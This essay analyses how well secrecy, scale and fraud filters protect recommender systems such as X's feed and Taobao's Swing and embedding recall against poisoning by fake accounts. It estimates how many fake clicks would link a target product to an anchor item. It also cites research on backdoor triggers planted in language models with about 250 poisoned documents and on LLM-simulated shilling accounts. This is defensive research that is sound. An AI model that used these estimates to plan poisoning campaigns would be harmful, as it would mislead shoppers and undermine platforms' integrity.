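X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has published much of its recommendation code. If secrecy were the main protection against manipulation, publishing the code should have made X easier to manipulate.

Twitter's first release, in 2023, included the weights in its ranking formula, which determine how much each predicted reaction, such as a reply or a complaint, raises or lowers a post's score. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* warned that people could use such information to game the system. It also noted that platforms change their weights often, and Twitter had already updated the published ones.

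X released the code for a new system on 20 January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised updates every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted that the release showed the system's structure but not exactly how it evaluated posts. In May, X (2026) added a version that outsiders could run from start to finish, and components for analysing posts, choosing advertisements and finding candidates.

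In July, Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review. Hutchinson noted in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026) that earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. Musk also said that outside reviewers would check whether the live system matched the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Without such a check, an attacker can't be sure that the published details are the ones in use.

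A much fuller release followed on 13 August 2026. It included the working weights, the Phoenix ranking model, and the rules that decide whether a post is visible, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like", 2026). Pensler's *Auf GitHub* adds that the code covers the filter for problematic content. Neither lists users' private histories among the published material.

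The weight for copying a link shows what such a release gives away. If the weights still multiply predicted probabilities, as they did in 2023, the part of a post's score that comes from these two actions is:

score = 1 × P(like) + 40 × P(copying the link)

For a reader with a 5% chance of liking the post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, this comes to 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09. The weight applies to the predicted chance that this reader will copy the link, not to the number of times other people have copied it. A thousand fake accounts that copy the link will raise the post's score for this reader only if they lead the model to predict a higher chance that she will copy it too. An attacker can learn from the published weight which action is worth faking, but not how many fake actions it would take.

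People quickly tried to use the published details. Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, drew lessons for musicians about video, replies and links. *x-algo*, a GitHub project, turned the May release into a toolkit for gaining attention on X. Both try to help people write posts that the system favours, which is not an attack if the posts are honest. They show demand for the information, but they are not evidence that fake accounts became more effective. Testing that would require comparing manipulation on X before and after the releases, and only the company has the necessary records of fake activity, so X's openness is a weaker test of the premise than it first appears.

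### How much crude attackers lose

Many attackers make their accounts click on the target and a few popular items without trying to learn anything about the model. In the 2018 test on Amazon's video ratings, when the attacker didn't know the model, choosing the other items at random worked almost as well as optimising the choice. If simple methods generally work nearly as well as optimised ones, hiding the model gives little protection.

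The later studies mostly found a larger gap. When Agate and colleagues attacked a neural-network recommender with 3% fake users, the hit ratio was about 25% for their method, 9.5% for a method that linked the target to popular items, and 2% for random profiles. The LOKI paper reported an even larger difference. These comparisons may exaggerate how much an attacker's knowledge helps, because researchers presenting a new attack have little reason to find the best version of an old one.

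Crude attackers can also make up for knowing little about the system by using more accounts. In the Reverse Attack tests on Amazon's digital music ratings, an attacker with full knowledge reached 7.7% of users with 1% fake users, or about 4,800 accounts. The cruder bandwagon attack reached 5.7% with 3% (about 14,300 accounts) and 20% with 5% (about 23,900). It would therefore have needed between three and five times as many accounts to match the informed attacker, and up to three times as many to match Reverse Attack, which used only recommendation lists.

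The first premise is therefore true in a weaker form. Secrecy makes each fake account less effective and the result harder to predict, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has accounts to waste. It least protects lists of related items in a small category, where anyone can see the recommender's output. Personal feeds drawn from a huge catalogue are better protected, because an outsider can see only a few of those feeds and a tiny part of the data behind them.

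## Whether billions of users and items dilute fake data

The second premise is that a large service has so much genuine data that anything an attacker can afford to add makes no difference. Taobao is a good test because its owner, Alibaba, has published the size of the site's log, the formulas it used to learn from the log and some of the rules it used to clean the data. In 2018 the site had about one billion users and two billion products, and sellers were adding or updating millions of products every hour.

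### Taobao's embedding system

The 2018 paper by Wang and colleagues describes how Taobao chose candidates for its app's home page. For each product a shopper had viewed, the system found similar products by comparing embeddings, and a separate neural network then ranked them.

Before training, the system dropped any click after which the shopper left within a second. It also removed all activity by accounts that had bought 1,000 products or made more than 3,500 clicks in less than three months, because Alibaba's engineers had found that such accounts were very likely to be spam. Finally, it removed products that sellers had edited so heavily that the listing now described something else.

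The system then cut each person's history into one-hour sessions, since tastes drift and processing whole histories would take too much computation. A shopper who looks at a stove, a tent and a lantern within an hour adds one move from the stove to the tent and one from the tent to the lantern. Looking at a piano stool the next day adds no move from the lantern. All shoppers' moves together form a weighted graph, in which M(i,j) is the number of times anyone went straight from product i to product j.

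A program next took random walks through this graph. From product i, the chance of stepping to product j was:

P(j | i) = M(i,j) / Σₖ M(i,k)

If shoppers made 10,000 moves from the stove and 2,000 of them went to the lantern, a walk that reaches the stove continues to the lantern 20% of the time. In the published tests, each walk was ten products long.

Skip-gram, a method first used to learn the meanings of words from the words around them, turned the walks into embeddings. It treats a walk like a sentence, and products within five places of each other as neighbours. For each product i and neighbour j, training tries to increase this quantity:

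log σ(eᵢ · eⱼ) + Σₜ log σ(−eᵢ · eₜ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here eᵢ and eⱼ are the two embeddings, and the sum is over a few randomly chosen products t. The first term rises when neighbours have a large dot product, and the second rises when random pairs have a small one.

Walks let a link between two products affect others nearby. If 20% of steps from the lantern lead to the stove, and 5% of steps from the stove lead to the tent, then 1% of walks from the lantern reach the tent in two steps through the stove. This happens even if no shopper has ever gone straight from the lantern to the tent.

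The final version combined each product's own embedding with embeddings for its shop, brand and other side information, of which Taobao used twelve types:

Hᵥ = Σⱼ exp(aᵥⱼ) Wᵥⱼ / Σⱼ exp(aᵥⱼ)

In this formula, Wᵥ₀ is product v's own embedding, the other Wᵥⱼ are the embeddings of its side information, and training sets the weights aᵥⱼ. In the examples Wang and colleagues examined, the product's own embedding had the largest weight, followed by the shop's. For a new product, the system used the average of the embeddings of its side information.

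The log covered three months and had about 600 billion entries after spam removal. The system split the graph into pieces of about 50 million products, generated 150 billion walks and trained on 100 GPUs. The whole process, from reading the log to listing similar products, took less than six hours. Fake moves could therefore start to affect the candidates the same day and would stay in the data for up to three months.

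This system dates from 2017, when it beat three alternatives in a week of live tests, and Taobao has probably replaced it. *PI2I* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) mentions it only as an early method, and describes a newer one that Taobao now uses for everyone's home-page recommendations. *TBGRecall* (2025) describes a generative model for the same page that predicts an embedding for the shopper's next session and looks for products close to it. *TSGR* (Zhan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a generative system that Alibaba developed for Taobao's search. But the older system is still useful for testing the premise, because its size and formulas are public.

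### From laboratory ratios to accounts

Mao and colleagues tested their IndirectAD attack at poisoning ratios as low as 0.05%. On the MovieLens dataset with 6,040 users, that is three accounts, which one person could open in a few minutes. On a service with a billion users, the same ratio is 500,000 accounts, and the 1% used in many earlier studies would be ten million.

Taobao's cleaning rules allow the same calculation for clicks. One per cent of the log is 6 billion entries. An account that stayed within the rules' limit could add at most 3,500 in three months, so an attacker would need about 1.7 million accounts. The average genuine user adds about 600 entries, so a fake account at the limit adds almost as many as six genuine users. If the fake accounts clicked no more than the average user, the attacker would need 10 million of them.

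These figures support the premise if the attacker wants to make Taobao's recommendations worse in general. But they measure fake data as a share of all data on the site, a share few sellers have reason to care about.

### The traffic of a single product

A seller who wants a tent to appear beside a particular stove competes only with what other shoppers do after viewing that stove. Suppose the log contains 10,000 genuine moves away from the stove, none of them to the tent. If fake accounts add m moves from the stove to the tent, the tent's share of the random-walk steps from the stove is:

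m / (10,000 + m)

For a share of 5%, m must be at least 500 / 0.95, or 526.3, so the attacker needs 527 fake moves. The calculation does not include the number of users or products on the site, and neither does the co-visitation formula that YouTube once used. Even if each account made only one fake move, the attacker would need about a thousandth of the 500,000 accounts estimated from the laboratory ratio.

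The table applies this to products with different amounts of traffic. The figures for the average product and the whole site are upper limits because they are calculated as if every log entry led to another view in the same session.

| Where the walk starts | Genuine moves in three months | Fake moves for 5% of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| The average product | 300 | 16 |
| The stove | 10,000 | 527 |
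| A very popular product | 1 million | 52,632 |
| Every product on Taobao | 600 billion | About 32 billion |

Each fake move takes two clicks, one on the starting product and one on the target. At the limit of 3,500 clicks per account, 32 billion moves would take about 18 million accounts. An attacker therefore has little hope of making the tent follow every product on Taobao, but needs very few fake moves if the anchor item is an ordinary product.

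Size gives little protection here because dilution depends on how much genuine activity there is per item, and a large catalogue spreads that activity thinly. The MovieLens dataset with a million ratings, which researchers can attack on a single computer, has about 3,700 films, or about 270 ratings per film. Taobao had more than 160,000 times as many users, but its average of 300 entries per product was only slightly higher. If Taobao doubled both its users and its products, the average product would have the same traffic as before.

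### What the calculation leaves out

A 5% share of the steps from the stove doesn't guarantee that the tent becomes a candidate. It may be one of the largest shares if shoppers go from the stove to thousands of different products, but it probably isn't enough if ten rival products have 9% each. An outsider can't see these shares, and Wang and colleagues don't say how many similar products the system kept for each item.

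Random sampling adds uncertainty. If Taobao's 150 billion walks started evenly from all products, 75 of them started at the stove. If each had a 5% chance of going straight to the tent, about four would do so, but there is a 2% chance that none would. Walks that start at other products also pass through the stove, so the share that moves on to the tent varies less. The model then has to fit the fake link alongside everything else it learns about both products, so the same number of fake moves could have different effects in two training runs.

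Side information can weaken the attack too. Suppose the tent's own embedding has a weight of a = 1 and its shop's has a weight of a = 0, with no other side information. The tent's own embedding then makes up e / (e + 1), or 73%, of the combined one. If fake moves shift the tent's own embedding from (2, 1) to (1, 2) and the shop's stays at (3, 1), the combined embedding moves from (2.27, 1) to (1.54, 1.73), only 73% as far as the tent's own embedding. The shop's embedding would stay in place if the shop sold thousands of other products, but the fake moves would shift it too if the shop were new and sold only the tent.

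The published cleaning rules remove only very brief visits and very active accounts, so they would not catch 527 accounts that each made one extra move. Taobao also ran an anti-spam process on the log. Wang and colleagues don't describe it, but it may have removed some of the accounts. Any candidate that remained still had to get through the ranking network.

### Swing and groups of accounts

Another of Alibaba's methods treats groups of users differently. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Large Scale Product Graph Construction for Recommendation in E-commerce*, describe Swing, which measures the similarity of two products by looking at pairs of people who clicked on both. One person who clicks on a stove and a piano stool may have done so by accident, but two people who do the same are better evidence of a connection. The score is:

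s(i,j) = Σᵤ Σᵥ 1 / ( √|Iᵤ| × √|Iᵥ| × (α + |Iᵤ ∩ Iᵥ|) )

The sums cover pairs of different users u and v who clicked on both products. |Iᵤ| is the number of products that u clicked on, |Iᵤ ∩ Iᵥ| is the number that both users clicked on, and α is a smoothing constant. A pair counts for less if the two users are very active or clicked on many of the same products.

To see how this affects fake accounts, suppose α is 1 and each pair is counted once. Suppose also that 100 genuine shoppers each clicked on 100 products, including the stove and the lantern, and that no two of them clicked on any other product in common. They form 4,950 pairs, each worth 1 / (10 × 10 × 3), or 1/300, so the lantern's score is 16.5.

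Suppose fake accounts click only on the stove and the tent. Each pair of accounts adds 1 / (√2 × √2 × 3), or 1/6, to the score. Ten accounts form 45 pairs and score 7.5, while 20 accounts form 190 pairs and score 31.7. Doubling the number of accounts more than quadruples the score because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of accounts. Fifteen of these accounts would outscore the 100 genuine shoppers, whereas an attacker would need more than 100 if the system simply counted people who clicked on both products.

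The result changes if a promotion firm uses the same accounts for many clients. If every fake account clicks on the same 100 products, each pair of accounts adds only 1 / (10 × 10 × 101) to the score, and the firm needs 578 accounts to beat the lantern's score. Coordinated accounts are therefore more effective under Swing when they concentrate on very few products than when they share a long list.

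Yang, Zhu and colleagues designed Swing to cope with accidental clicks, not deliberate ones. Alibaba Cloud's *Improved swing similarity algorithm*, a guide updated in March 2026, shows how Swing can go wrong even without an attack. In its example, ten Real Madrid fans have watched the same 200 videos about their team, including videos A and C. One of them has also watched an obscure music video, B, and so has a music lover who has seen A. The ten fans form 45 pairs, but each pair shares 200 videos and so adds only 1/201 to the score for A and C, which comes to 0.22. Only one pair has watched both A and B, but those are the only two videos it shares, so A and B score 1/3. The system therefore wrongly treats B as more similar to A than C is.

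The improved version lets a company require a minimum number of people who clicked on both items, but the default is zero. Apache Flink, a free data-processing program, has its own version of Swing that also lets a company set a minimum number of actions per user, which could exclude accounts that click on only two products.

Limits on computation also affect the number of accounts an attacker needs. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Swing Train*, the standard version uses at most 1,000 users per item by default, and picks them at random if there are more. If 100,000 people have clicked on the stove, each has about a 1% chance of selection. The attacker would need about 1,500 accounts to have 15 in the sample on average. With sampling, the number of accounts needed depends on the anchor's popularity again, though still not on the size of the site. These are default settings for Alibaba's cloud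 customers, and Taobao's own settings may differ.

Taobao still uses Swing in the newer home-page system that PI2I describes, where it lists the 1,250 most similar products for each product a shopper has clicked on. Older methods typically kept about 50, so getting onto the list is now easier. But a second model then scores roughly 100,000 candidates for each shopper and keeps about 4,000. It uses the seller, the brand, the price difference and the shopper's own history, so it may drop a tent with a false link to a piano stool. In a live test, products from the new system made up 31.7% of what shoppers saw, and those from the older version of Swing made up 10.6%.

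### A theorem about the average effect

The strongest theoretical support for dilution comes from Yan and Van Roy, in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009). They proved that for some recommenders, the average effect of fake data has a limit that depends on just two numbers:

distortion ≤ (1/n) × ln( 1 / (1 − r) )

In the theorem, r is the fake users' share of all users in the training data, and n is the number of products that the person receiving recommendations has already rated. Distortion is the average difference between the predictions with and without the fake data. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

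Yan and Van Roy also convert the limit into ordinary units. If ratings run from 0 to 1, the typical (root-mean-square) change in a predicted rating is at most:

√( (1/2n) × ln( 1 / (1 − r) ) )

If fake users make up 10% of the data and a person has rated 22 products, the limit is 0.049, so a system that would otherwise predict likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time would still be right at least 75% of the time. With 0.05% fake users and 100 rated products, the limit falls to 0.0016.

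The theorem holds even if attackers know every genuine rating and coordinate all their accounts, but it makes strong assumptions about the recommender. The recommender has to be linear, meaning that what it learns from two sets of data together is the weighted average of what it would learn from each alone. It also has to describe genuine users correctly, because the proof assumes that a new user's ratings follow the pattern the recommender learned from honest data. As the new user rates more products, it becomes clearer that she resembles the honest users, and the fake ones have less influence on the predictions made for her.

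A recommender that relies on each person's nearest neighbours does not have this protection. Yan and Van Roy construct an example in which half the profiles are fake. Each fake profile copies a genuine one and fills in the missing ratings with wrong answers, so the two are always equally similar to a new user. The distortion stays at about 0.24 however many products that user rates. In tests on Netflix film ratings, with fake profiles making up 10% to 50% of the total, the distortion far exceeded the theorem's limit for a nearest-neighbour method but stayed below it for a linear method and a nearly linear one.

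The proof doesn't cover Swing, whose scores grow with the square of the number of accounts, or the neural networks in current systems. It also limits only the average over many products. Yan and Van Roy say that it guarantees nothing about any one product, so it doesn't rule out an attack that promotes a single tent.

The theorem does imply a weaker limit for one product, because the total distortion over all n products can't exceed ln(1/(1 − r)). With 0.05% fake users, the typical change in the tent's predicted rating is at most 0.016, even if the attack affects nothing else. But this is an average over users, so the change could be as large as 0.16 for 1% of them and zero for the rest. On Taobao, 1% of users is ten million people. Even a change of 0.016 could move the tent past many rivals if their predicted ratings are close together, which is likely in a catalogue of two billion products.

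### Sixty playlists or 250

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) used music playlists to test how much a small group can achieve in practice. In the study, fans want a streaming service to recommend a little-known artist, so each fan adds the same new song to one of their own playlists and changes nothing else. This is not an attack when done openly, but secret accounts could do the same.

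The researchers used a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to all its users, and trained it on a million Spotify playlists. They measured success by amplification, which is the share of other people's playlists for which the model recommends the song, divided by the share of training playlists that contain it. An amplification of 1 means a song in 0.1% of the training playlists is recommended for 0.1% of the others.

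The song's position in the playlist made a large difference. Adding it at random positions in 0.02% of the playlists, or about 200, had no effect. The best method for small groups was to put it directly after the rarest song in each playlist, which gave an average amplification of 22.8. Almost half of the songs in the dataset appeared only once, so adding the song after one of these could provide the only evidence of what should follow it. Groups with more than about 1,000 playlists could also succeed by placing the song before popular ones.

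The paper's introduction says that as few as 60 playlists can achieve an amplification of up to 25, but the detailed results give that figure for 0.025% of the data, which is about 250 playlists. At an amplification of 25, a song would be recommended for 0.15% of other playlists if the group had 60 playlists and 0.6% if it had 250. The paper also reports 40 times as many recommendations as an average song in the same number of playlists gets. This exceeds 25 because the average song at this level gets a smaller share of recommendations than its share of the training data. A group with 2% of the playlists achieved an amplification of only about 10, but its song was recommended for about 20% of other playlists.

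Fans would not need inside information to do this. The researchers tested using Spotify's public play counts to find the rarest songs. Fans with 0.1% of the playlists still got about half the amplification they would have had with full knowledge of the training data, even though the play counts were at least seven years newer than the playlists.

This is good evidence that a small group can have a disproportionate effect where genuine data is sparse. It is weaker evidence about fake accounts on a live service, because the experiment was offline and the group's playlists came from real people. A firm would have to create convincing fake playlists and get them past any filters. The study also kept the total number of playlists constant, so it doesn't show what 250 playlists could achieve among a billion. They might still dominate the recommendations that follow a few rare songs, but they would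 probably reach a much smaller share of listeners.

Research on language models provides a clearer case in which the amount of genuine data hardly matters. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents could make models of very different sizes produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The clean text had no examples of the trigger to counter the poisoned ones, whereas genuine shoppers keep supplying evidence about what goes with a stove.

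### Goals that scale defeats

Scale is a strong defence against attackers who want to damage recommendations in general or make one product follow every other product. Based on Taobao's figures, either attack would take millions of accounts. Scale also protects the most popular products. If an item has a million genuine steps leading from it to other items, an attacker would need to add more than 50,000 fake ones to make up 5% of the total.

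A platform's size does little to protect ordinary products, small categories and people with unusual tastes, because they have little genuine data to dilute the fake data. It does nothing to protect a person whose own history an attacker has altered. Each of these attacks reaches few people, but that may be enough for a seller. If all 10,000 of the shoppers who moved on from the stove had seen the tent and 1% had bought it, the seller would have gained 100 sales in three months.

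In the random-walk example, an attacker needs about one fake move for every 19 genuine ones, whether the anchor is obscure or famous. Reaching a larger audience takes more fake moves in total, but the number per potential viewer stays the same. To reach ten million people, an attacker would need at least 1,000 anchors like the stove and about 527,000 fake moves. Those moves take just over a million clicks, or about two millionths of Taobao's log. Finding suitable anchors would be harder. The tent has only one embedding, so it can be close to many kinds of camping equipment at once, but not to pianos, dresses and phone cases as well.

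## Fraud filters between the click and the training set

In the Taobao example, an attacker needs 527 fake moves to make 5% of the steps leaving a stove lead to a tent, if all the fake moves reach the training data. The third premise is that most won't, because the company first removes or discounts suspicious activity. If a filter lets through a share s of the fake moves, the attacker needs 1/s times as many. Removing half raises the number to 1,053, and removing 98% raises it to 26,316. The protection therefore depends on how much fraud the filter misses, which is very hard to measure.

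### Rules, traffic and groups

The simplest filters are fixed rules. Taobao, for example, once applied a limit of 3,500 clicks in under three months to each account. A company can apply such a rule to billions of records and easily explain it to a seller who complains, but the rule misses groups of accounts that each stay under the limit.

Other filters look for unusual traffic over time. They often use the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of k visits in a day when the average is λ and visitors arrive independently:

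P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

A two-Poisson model has one average for ordinary traffic and a higher one for inflated traffic. Suppose a tent gets an average of 20 visits on an ordinary day and 60 on a day when someone is inflating its traffic. For a day with 40 visits, the ratio of the two probabilities is:

(60/20)⁴⁰ × e^(−(60 − 20)) = 3⁴⁰ × e^(−40) ≈ 52

Forty visits are therefore 52 times as likely on an inflated day as on an ordinary one. But if only one day in 100 is inflated, the odds that a day with forty visits is inflated are 52 to 99, a probability of about 34%. The model also can't distinguish a hired crowd from a real one that arrived because a popular camper praised the tent.

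A group detector looks for sets of accounts that act on the same items. In a huge catalogue, two ordinary shoppers rarely click on the same obscure products, but accounts working for the same client have to. One common tool is the (α, β)-core. To find it, the program removes every account that clicked on fewer than α products and every product clicked by fewer than β accounts, and repeats this until there is nothing left to remove.

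With α = 2 and β = 5, six fake accounts that all click on the stove and the tent stay in the core. A shopper who clicked only on the stove and a rarely viewed rug drops out, because removing the rug leaves her with one product. But genuine shoppers who clicked on both the stove and a popular lantern also stay, so being in the core makes an account suspect but doesn't prove fraud.

These searches can be slow on a large site. *EnsemFDet* (2019) describes a method that splits the records into many samples, searches them in parallel and combines the results by voting. The method ran up to 100 times faster than earlier ones on real transactions from the Chinese online shop JD.com. Speed matters because a group becomes visible only after enough of its members have acted, and by then a recommender that trains continuously may have learned from their first clicks.

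### The coattails attack on Taobao

In *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (2021), Li, Li and colleagues described an attack they called "Ride Item's Coattails". A group of accounts clicks on popular products and a poor one, so that the recommender treats the products as related and shows the poor one to people interested in the popular ones. The attack is a commercial version of the fake co-visitation that researchers tested on YouTube in 2017.

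Li and colleagues presented the attack as new. Two years later, in *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023) called it a common kind of fraud on Taobao. Two of these researchers worked at Alibaba. The team's sample contained 3.1 million Taobao clicks by almost a million users. About 19,000 of the clicks (0.62%) were labeled as part of such an attack.

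This is strong evidence that people try to poison a large recommender in production. It doesn't show how common the attack is, because most of the clicks in the sample had no label and the sample may not be typical of the site. Yu and colleagues also don't report whether the poor products reached more shoppers.

Fraudsters work in groups to save money, since they need many fake clicks in a short time. Working in groups also makes them easier to find. When a promotion firm reuses its accounts for many clients, those accounts all click on the same unrelated products, which few genuine shoppers would do.

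### Alibaba's 2018 anti-fraud system

In 2018 Alibaba had a system that combined a search for connected accounts with a two-Poisson model of traffic. The search started from users the company already knew were dishonest and spread their scores to the products they had visited, then to those products' other visitors.

In a simple version of this method, known dishonest accounts have a score of 1 and all others start at 0. A product's score is the average of its visitors' scores, and an unknown account's score is the average of the scores of the products it visited. If three of a tent's four visitors are known offenders, the tent scores 0.75. If the fourth visitor's only other visit was to a stove with a score of 0.05, her score becomes 0.4. She may be a hired clicker whom the company hadn't identified, or a camper who liked the tent.

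In a test on 2.5 million items, 97.6% of the items the system flagged were fraudulent (its precision), and it flagged 97.9% of the fraudulent items (its recall). Alibaba also ran the system on the live site and confirmed 98.16% of its detections.

If this system missed fake moves at the same rate as it missed fraudulent items, the attacker promoting the tent would need about 48 times as many fake moves as without the system. But the test favoured the system because it started from known dishonest users, and fraud linked to known offenders is the easiest kind for the system to find. Only the traffic model would be left to catch new accounts with no such links.

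The live figure of 98.16% measures only precision, the share of detections that were confirmed. A system could reach it while missing ten times as many fraudulent items as it flagged. The company can't count the fraud its system missed unless someone discovers it another way.

### When fraud is rarer than in the test

Precision also depends on how common fraud is. If π is the fraudulent share of all items, r is the recall and f is the share of honest items that the system wrongly flags, then:

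precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

A system with the precision and recall that Alibaba reported might flag 1,000 items in a test. If fraud were ten times rarer and the system's false positive and false negative rates stayed the same, it would wrongly flag about as many honest items as before, because the number of honest items hardly changes if fraud was already a small share.

| | Fraud as common as in the test | Fraud ten times rarer |
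|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent items flagged | 976 | 98 |
| Fraudulent items missed | 21 | 2 |
| Honest items flagged | 24 | 24 |
| Precision | 0.976 | 0.80 |

One in five flagged items is now honest, although the system works as well as before. Precision evidently didn't fall like this on the live site. Fraud may have been as common there as in the test, or Alibaba may have flagged only the clearest cases. Flagging only the clearest cases protects honest sellers but misses more fraud.

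### A group detector with few labels

Yu and colleagues designed their 2023 model to detect the coattails attack. It estimates the probability that each account, and each click, is fraudulent. The model first records which of 11 cores, some stricter than others, each account and product belongs to. A neural network then combines these memberships with other information, such as numbers of purchases, and passes the result between the accounts and products that clicks connect. The model also sorts the accounts into 32 communities, because fraudsters tend to gather in a few of them.

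The researchers tested the model on their Taobao sample and on a public dataset from an attack-detection competition. They summarise each result with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R).

| Method | Taobao sample: F1 (precision, recall) | Competition data: F1 (precision, recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' model | 0.95 (0.93, 0.98) | 0.72 (0.62, 0.88) |
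| Best (α, β)-core | 0.81 (0.84, 0.78) | 0.63 (0.51, 0.84) |
| Li and colleagues' 2021 detector | 0.65 (0.48, 1.00) | 0.48 (0.39, 0.62) |

The new model clearly beat the older ones, but its results varied. On the competition data, nearly two in five of the clicks it flagged were legitimate. Yu and colleagues add that searching only for dense groups misses fraud on unpopular products, which have too few clicks for a group to stand out.

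All these figures rest on a small number of labels. Only about 4% of the clicks in the Taobao sample and 14% of those in the competition data were labelled. Some labels came from Alibaba's fraud experts, whose judgements were accurate but slow and expensive. Others came from a search for dense groups, which the experts then reviewed. In those cases, the team labelled clicks as attacks even when the experts weren't fully convinced.

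Yu and colleagues also hired buyers and sellers to carry out attacks on Taobao under its rules. This produced labels that were certain to be right, but the team concluded that it took too much money and other resources to be worthwhile. Real attacks could still be profitable, because a seller needs only one to work, while training a detector takes thousands of varied examples.

The test was also easier than live use. The researchers held back a random tenth of the labelled clicks and trained on the rest, so the model could learn from other clicks by the same groups. Its recall of 0.98 means it found 98% of the fraud that Alibaba had already identified, and the data would not include a kind of attack that the company had not noticed.

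Fraud made up about 15% of the labelled clicks in the Taobao sample, and the reported scores imply that the model wrongly flagged about 1.4% of legitimate clicks. If fraud were 1% of all clicks and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 0.93 to about 0.42, so most of the clicks the filter removed would be genuine.

### Simple filters in the laboratory

Most laboratory attacks are tested without a fraud filter, but "Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems" (2020) repeats its tests with one. The filter was a simple classifier trained on 800 fake and 800 genuine users, using six statistics about each user's ratings, and it removed everyone it flagged. The table shows the share of Yelp users who had the target business in their top ten recommendations.

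| Fake users, as a share of genuine ones | No filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 6.4% | 2.4% |
| 0.5% | 22.6% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 44.2% | 18.3% |
| 3% | 54.3% | 39.7% |
| 5% | 68.1% | 45.0% |

The classifier missed many of the fake users, and the attack still worked. But with 0.5% fake users, the filter removed almost four-fifths of the attack's effect. An attacker with 1% fake users did slightly worse with the filter than one with 0.5% did without it, so even this crude filter more than doubled the number of accounts needed to match the unfiltered 0.5% attack.

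A real filter might do better or worse. The researchers trained theirs on examples of the attack it had to detect, which a company facing a new method wouldn't have. But a company can also use information that isn't in a table of ratings, such as when an account was opened and which device it uses.

### Attacks with very few accounts

Some recent attacks are designed to use too few accounts to be easily noticed. Mao and colleagues note that a high poisoning ratio might raise suspicion and that many sites limit how many accounts people can register from one device or internet address. Their IndirectAD attack used as few as five accounts on the Amazon data.

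On a site with a billion users, the same poisoning ratio would require 500,000 accounts. Most or all of them would interact with the same trigger and target, which is the kind of pattern that group detectors look for. A low poisoning ratio therefore makes an attack hard to detect in a small dataset, but not necessarily on a large service.

In *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to find how small an attack can be before detection fails. They built a detector that links users who rated the same items and compared it with five others. They added 20, 60 or 100 fake users to a version of MovieLens that had 5,950 users.

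Their detector found nearly all the fake users in most tests and wrongly flagged at most 1% of genuine ones. Some of the older detectors also found the fake users, but with many more false alarms. One set of tests used 20 fake users from the attack that Tang and colleagues designed in 2020. A detector based on neural networks found all 20 but also flagged 4% of the genuine users, about 238 people. A company that removed every flagged user would have removed about 12 genuine users for each fake one.

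Feng and colleagues then reduced the number of fake users in a dataset from the Chinese review site Douban. With six fake users, their detector found all of them in eight of nine attacks and none in the ninth. With three, it found none in four of the nine attacks. A few accounts that have rated the same items can look like a coincidence, and a detector that flagged every such group would also flag many honest users.

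They argue that attacks this small do too little damage to matter. In the test of Tang and colleagues' attack with three fake users, the recommender's accuracy fell only from 78.8% to 77.9%. But accuracy measures how well the system recommends in general, and the test doesn't show how many people saw the target item. A seller who wants to promote one tent doesn't need to make other recommendations worse.

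This detector would also be hard to run on a large service because it compares every pair of users. It took 32 minutes on MovieLens, and if the time grows with the number of pairs, the same server would need about 1.7 million years for a billion users. Feng and colleagues suggest comparing each user only with the most similar ones. They also say they haven't tested the method on coordinated attacks, which are the kind Taobao faces, or on attacks with several targets.

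*Meet trick with trick*, a 2025 detection study, also describes small-scale poisoning as very difficult to characterise, and notes that defenders have little prior knowledge of what real attacks look like. By the earlier estimate, linking a target to an average Taobao product takes only 16 fake moves, so a handful of accounts might be enough. Fraud filters are therefore weakest for such low-traffic items, which a large service's genuine data also protects least.

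### Accounts driven by language models

Older kinds of fake user are often easy to detect because a simple formula chose what they rated. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* tests accounts in which a language model chooses the items, ratings and reviews to suit an invented person. It compares them with six older kinds of fake user on three small Amazon datasets. Two detectors, one of them trained on labelled examples, did worst on the language-model accounts.

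The language model improved the fake accounts' disguise more than their ability to promote the target. The largest dataset had 3,441 book buyers, and the attack added fake users equal to 5% of that number. On one recommender that used only ratings, the attack put the target in the top ten for 18.9% of people, the same share as an old method that links the target to popular items. On a recommender that also used reviews, the language model's accounts did better than any older kind but reached only 1.1% of people.

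The detectors worked mainly from ratings, and the study did not test whether a company could recognise the generated reviews. It also left out the cost of opening accounts and the technical records that a real site keeps about them. The language model was GPT-4o-mini, and much stronger models now exist, so convincing behaviour is probably easier to produce. But the accounts all have to act on the target, however varied their tastes are, and a large group of them still leaves a pattern that a company can search for.

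### What filters cost genuine users

Genuine users can behave like a group of fake accounts. The ten Real Madrid fans in Alibaba Cloud's example had all watched the same 200 videos, which made them an extremely dense group. Members of a hiking club who follow the same equipment advice may click on the same few products within a day or two.

Feng and colleagues' search for fraud in real reviews shows how hard it can be to tell fraudulent reviewers from honest ones. They ran their detector on about a million ratings from each of four datasets and flagged 10 or 11 people in each. One had rated 22 books and given 14 of them full marks, mostly with brief comments such as "I like this book". The only low rating came with the comment "Wish for a better ending". Feng and colleagues treat the contrast as a sign of manipulation, but an honest reader could easily have written both comments. They acknowledge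 that suspicious patterns may have innocent explanations, and that only further evidence, such as the platform's logs, could settle such cases.

Even a very low rate of false alarms affects many people on a large service. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of a billion users flags a million people. People notice when the company suspends their account, but they may never find out that it left their clicks out of training, and so can't complain.

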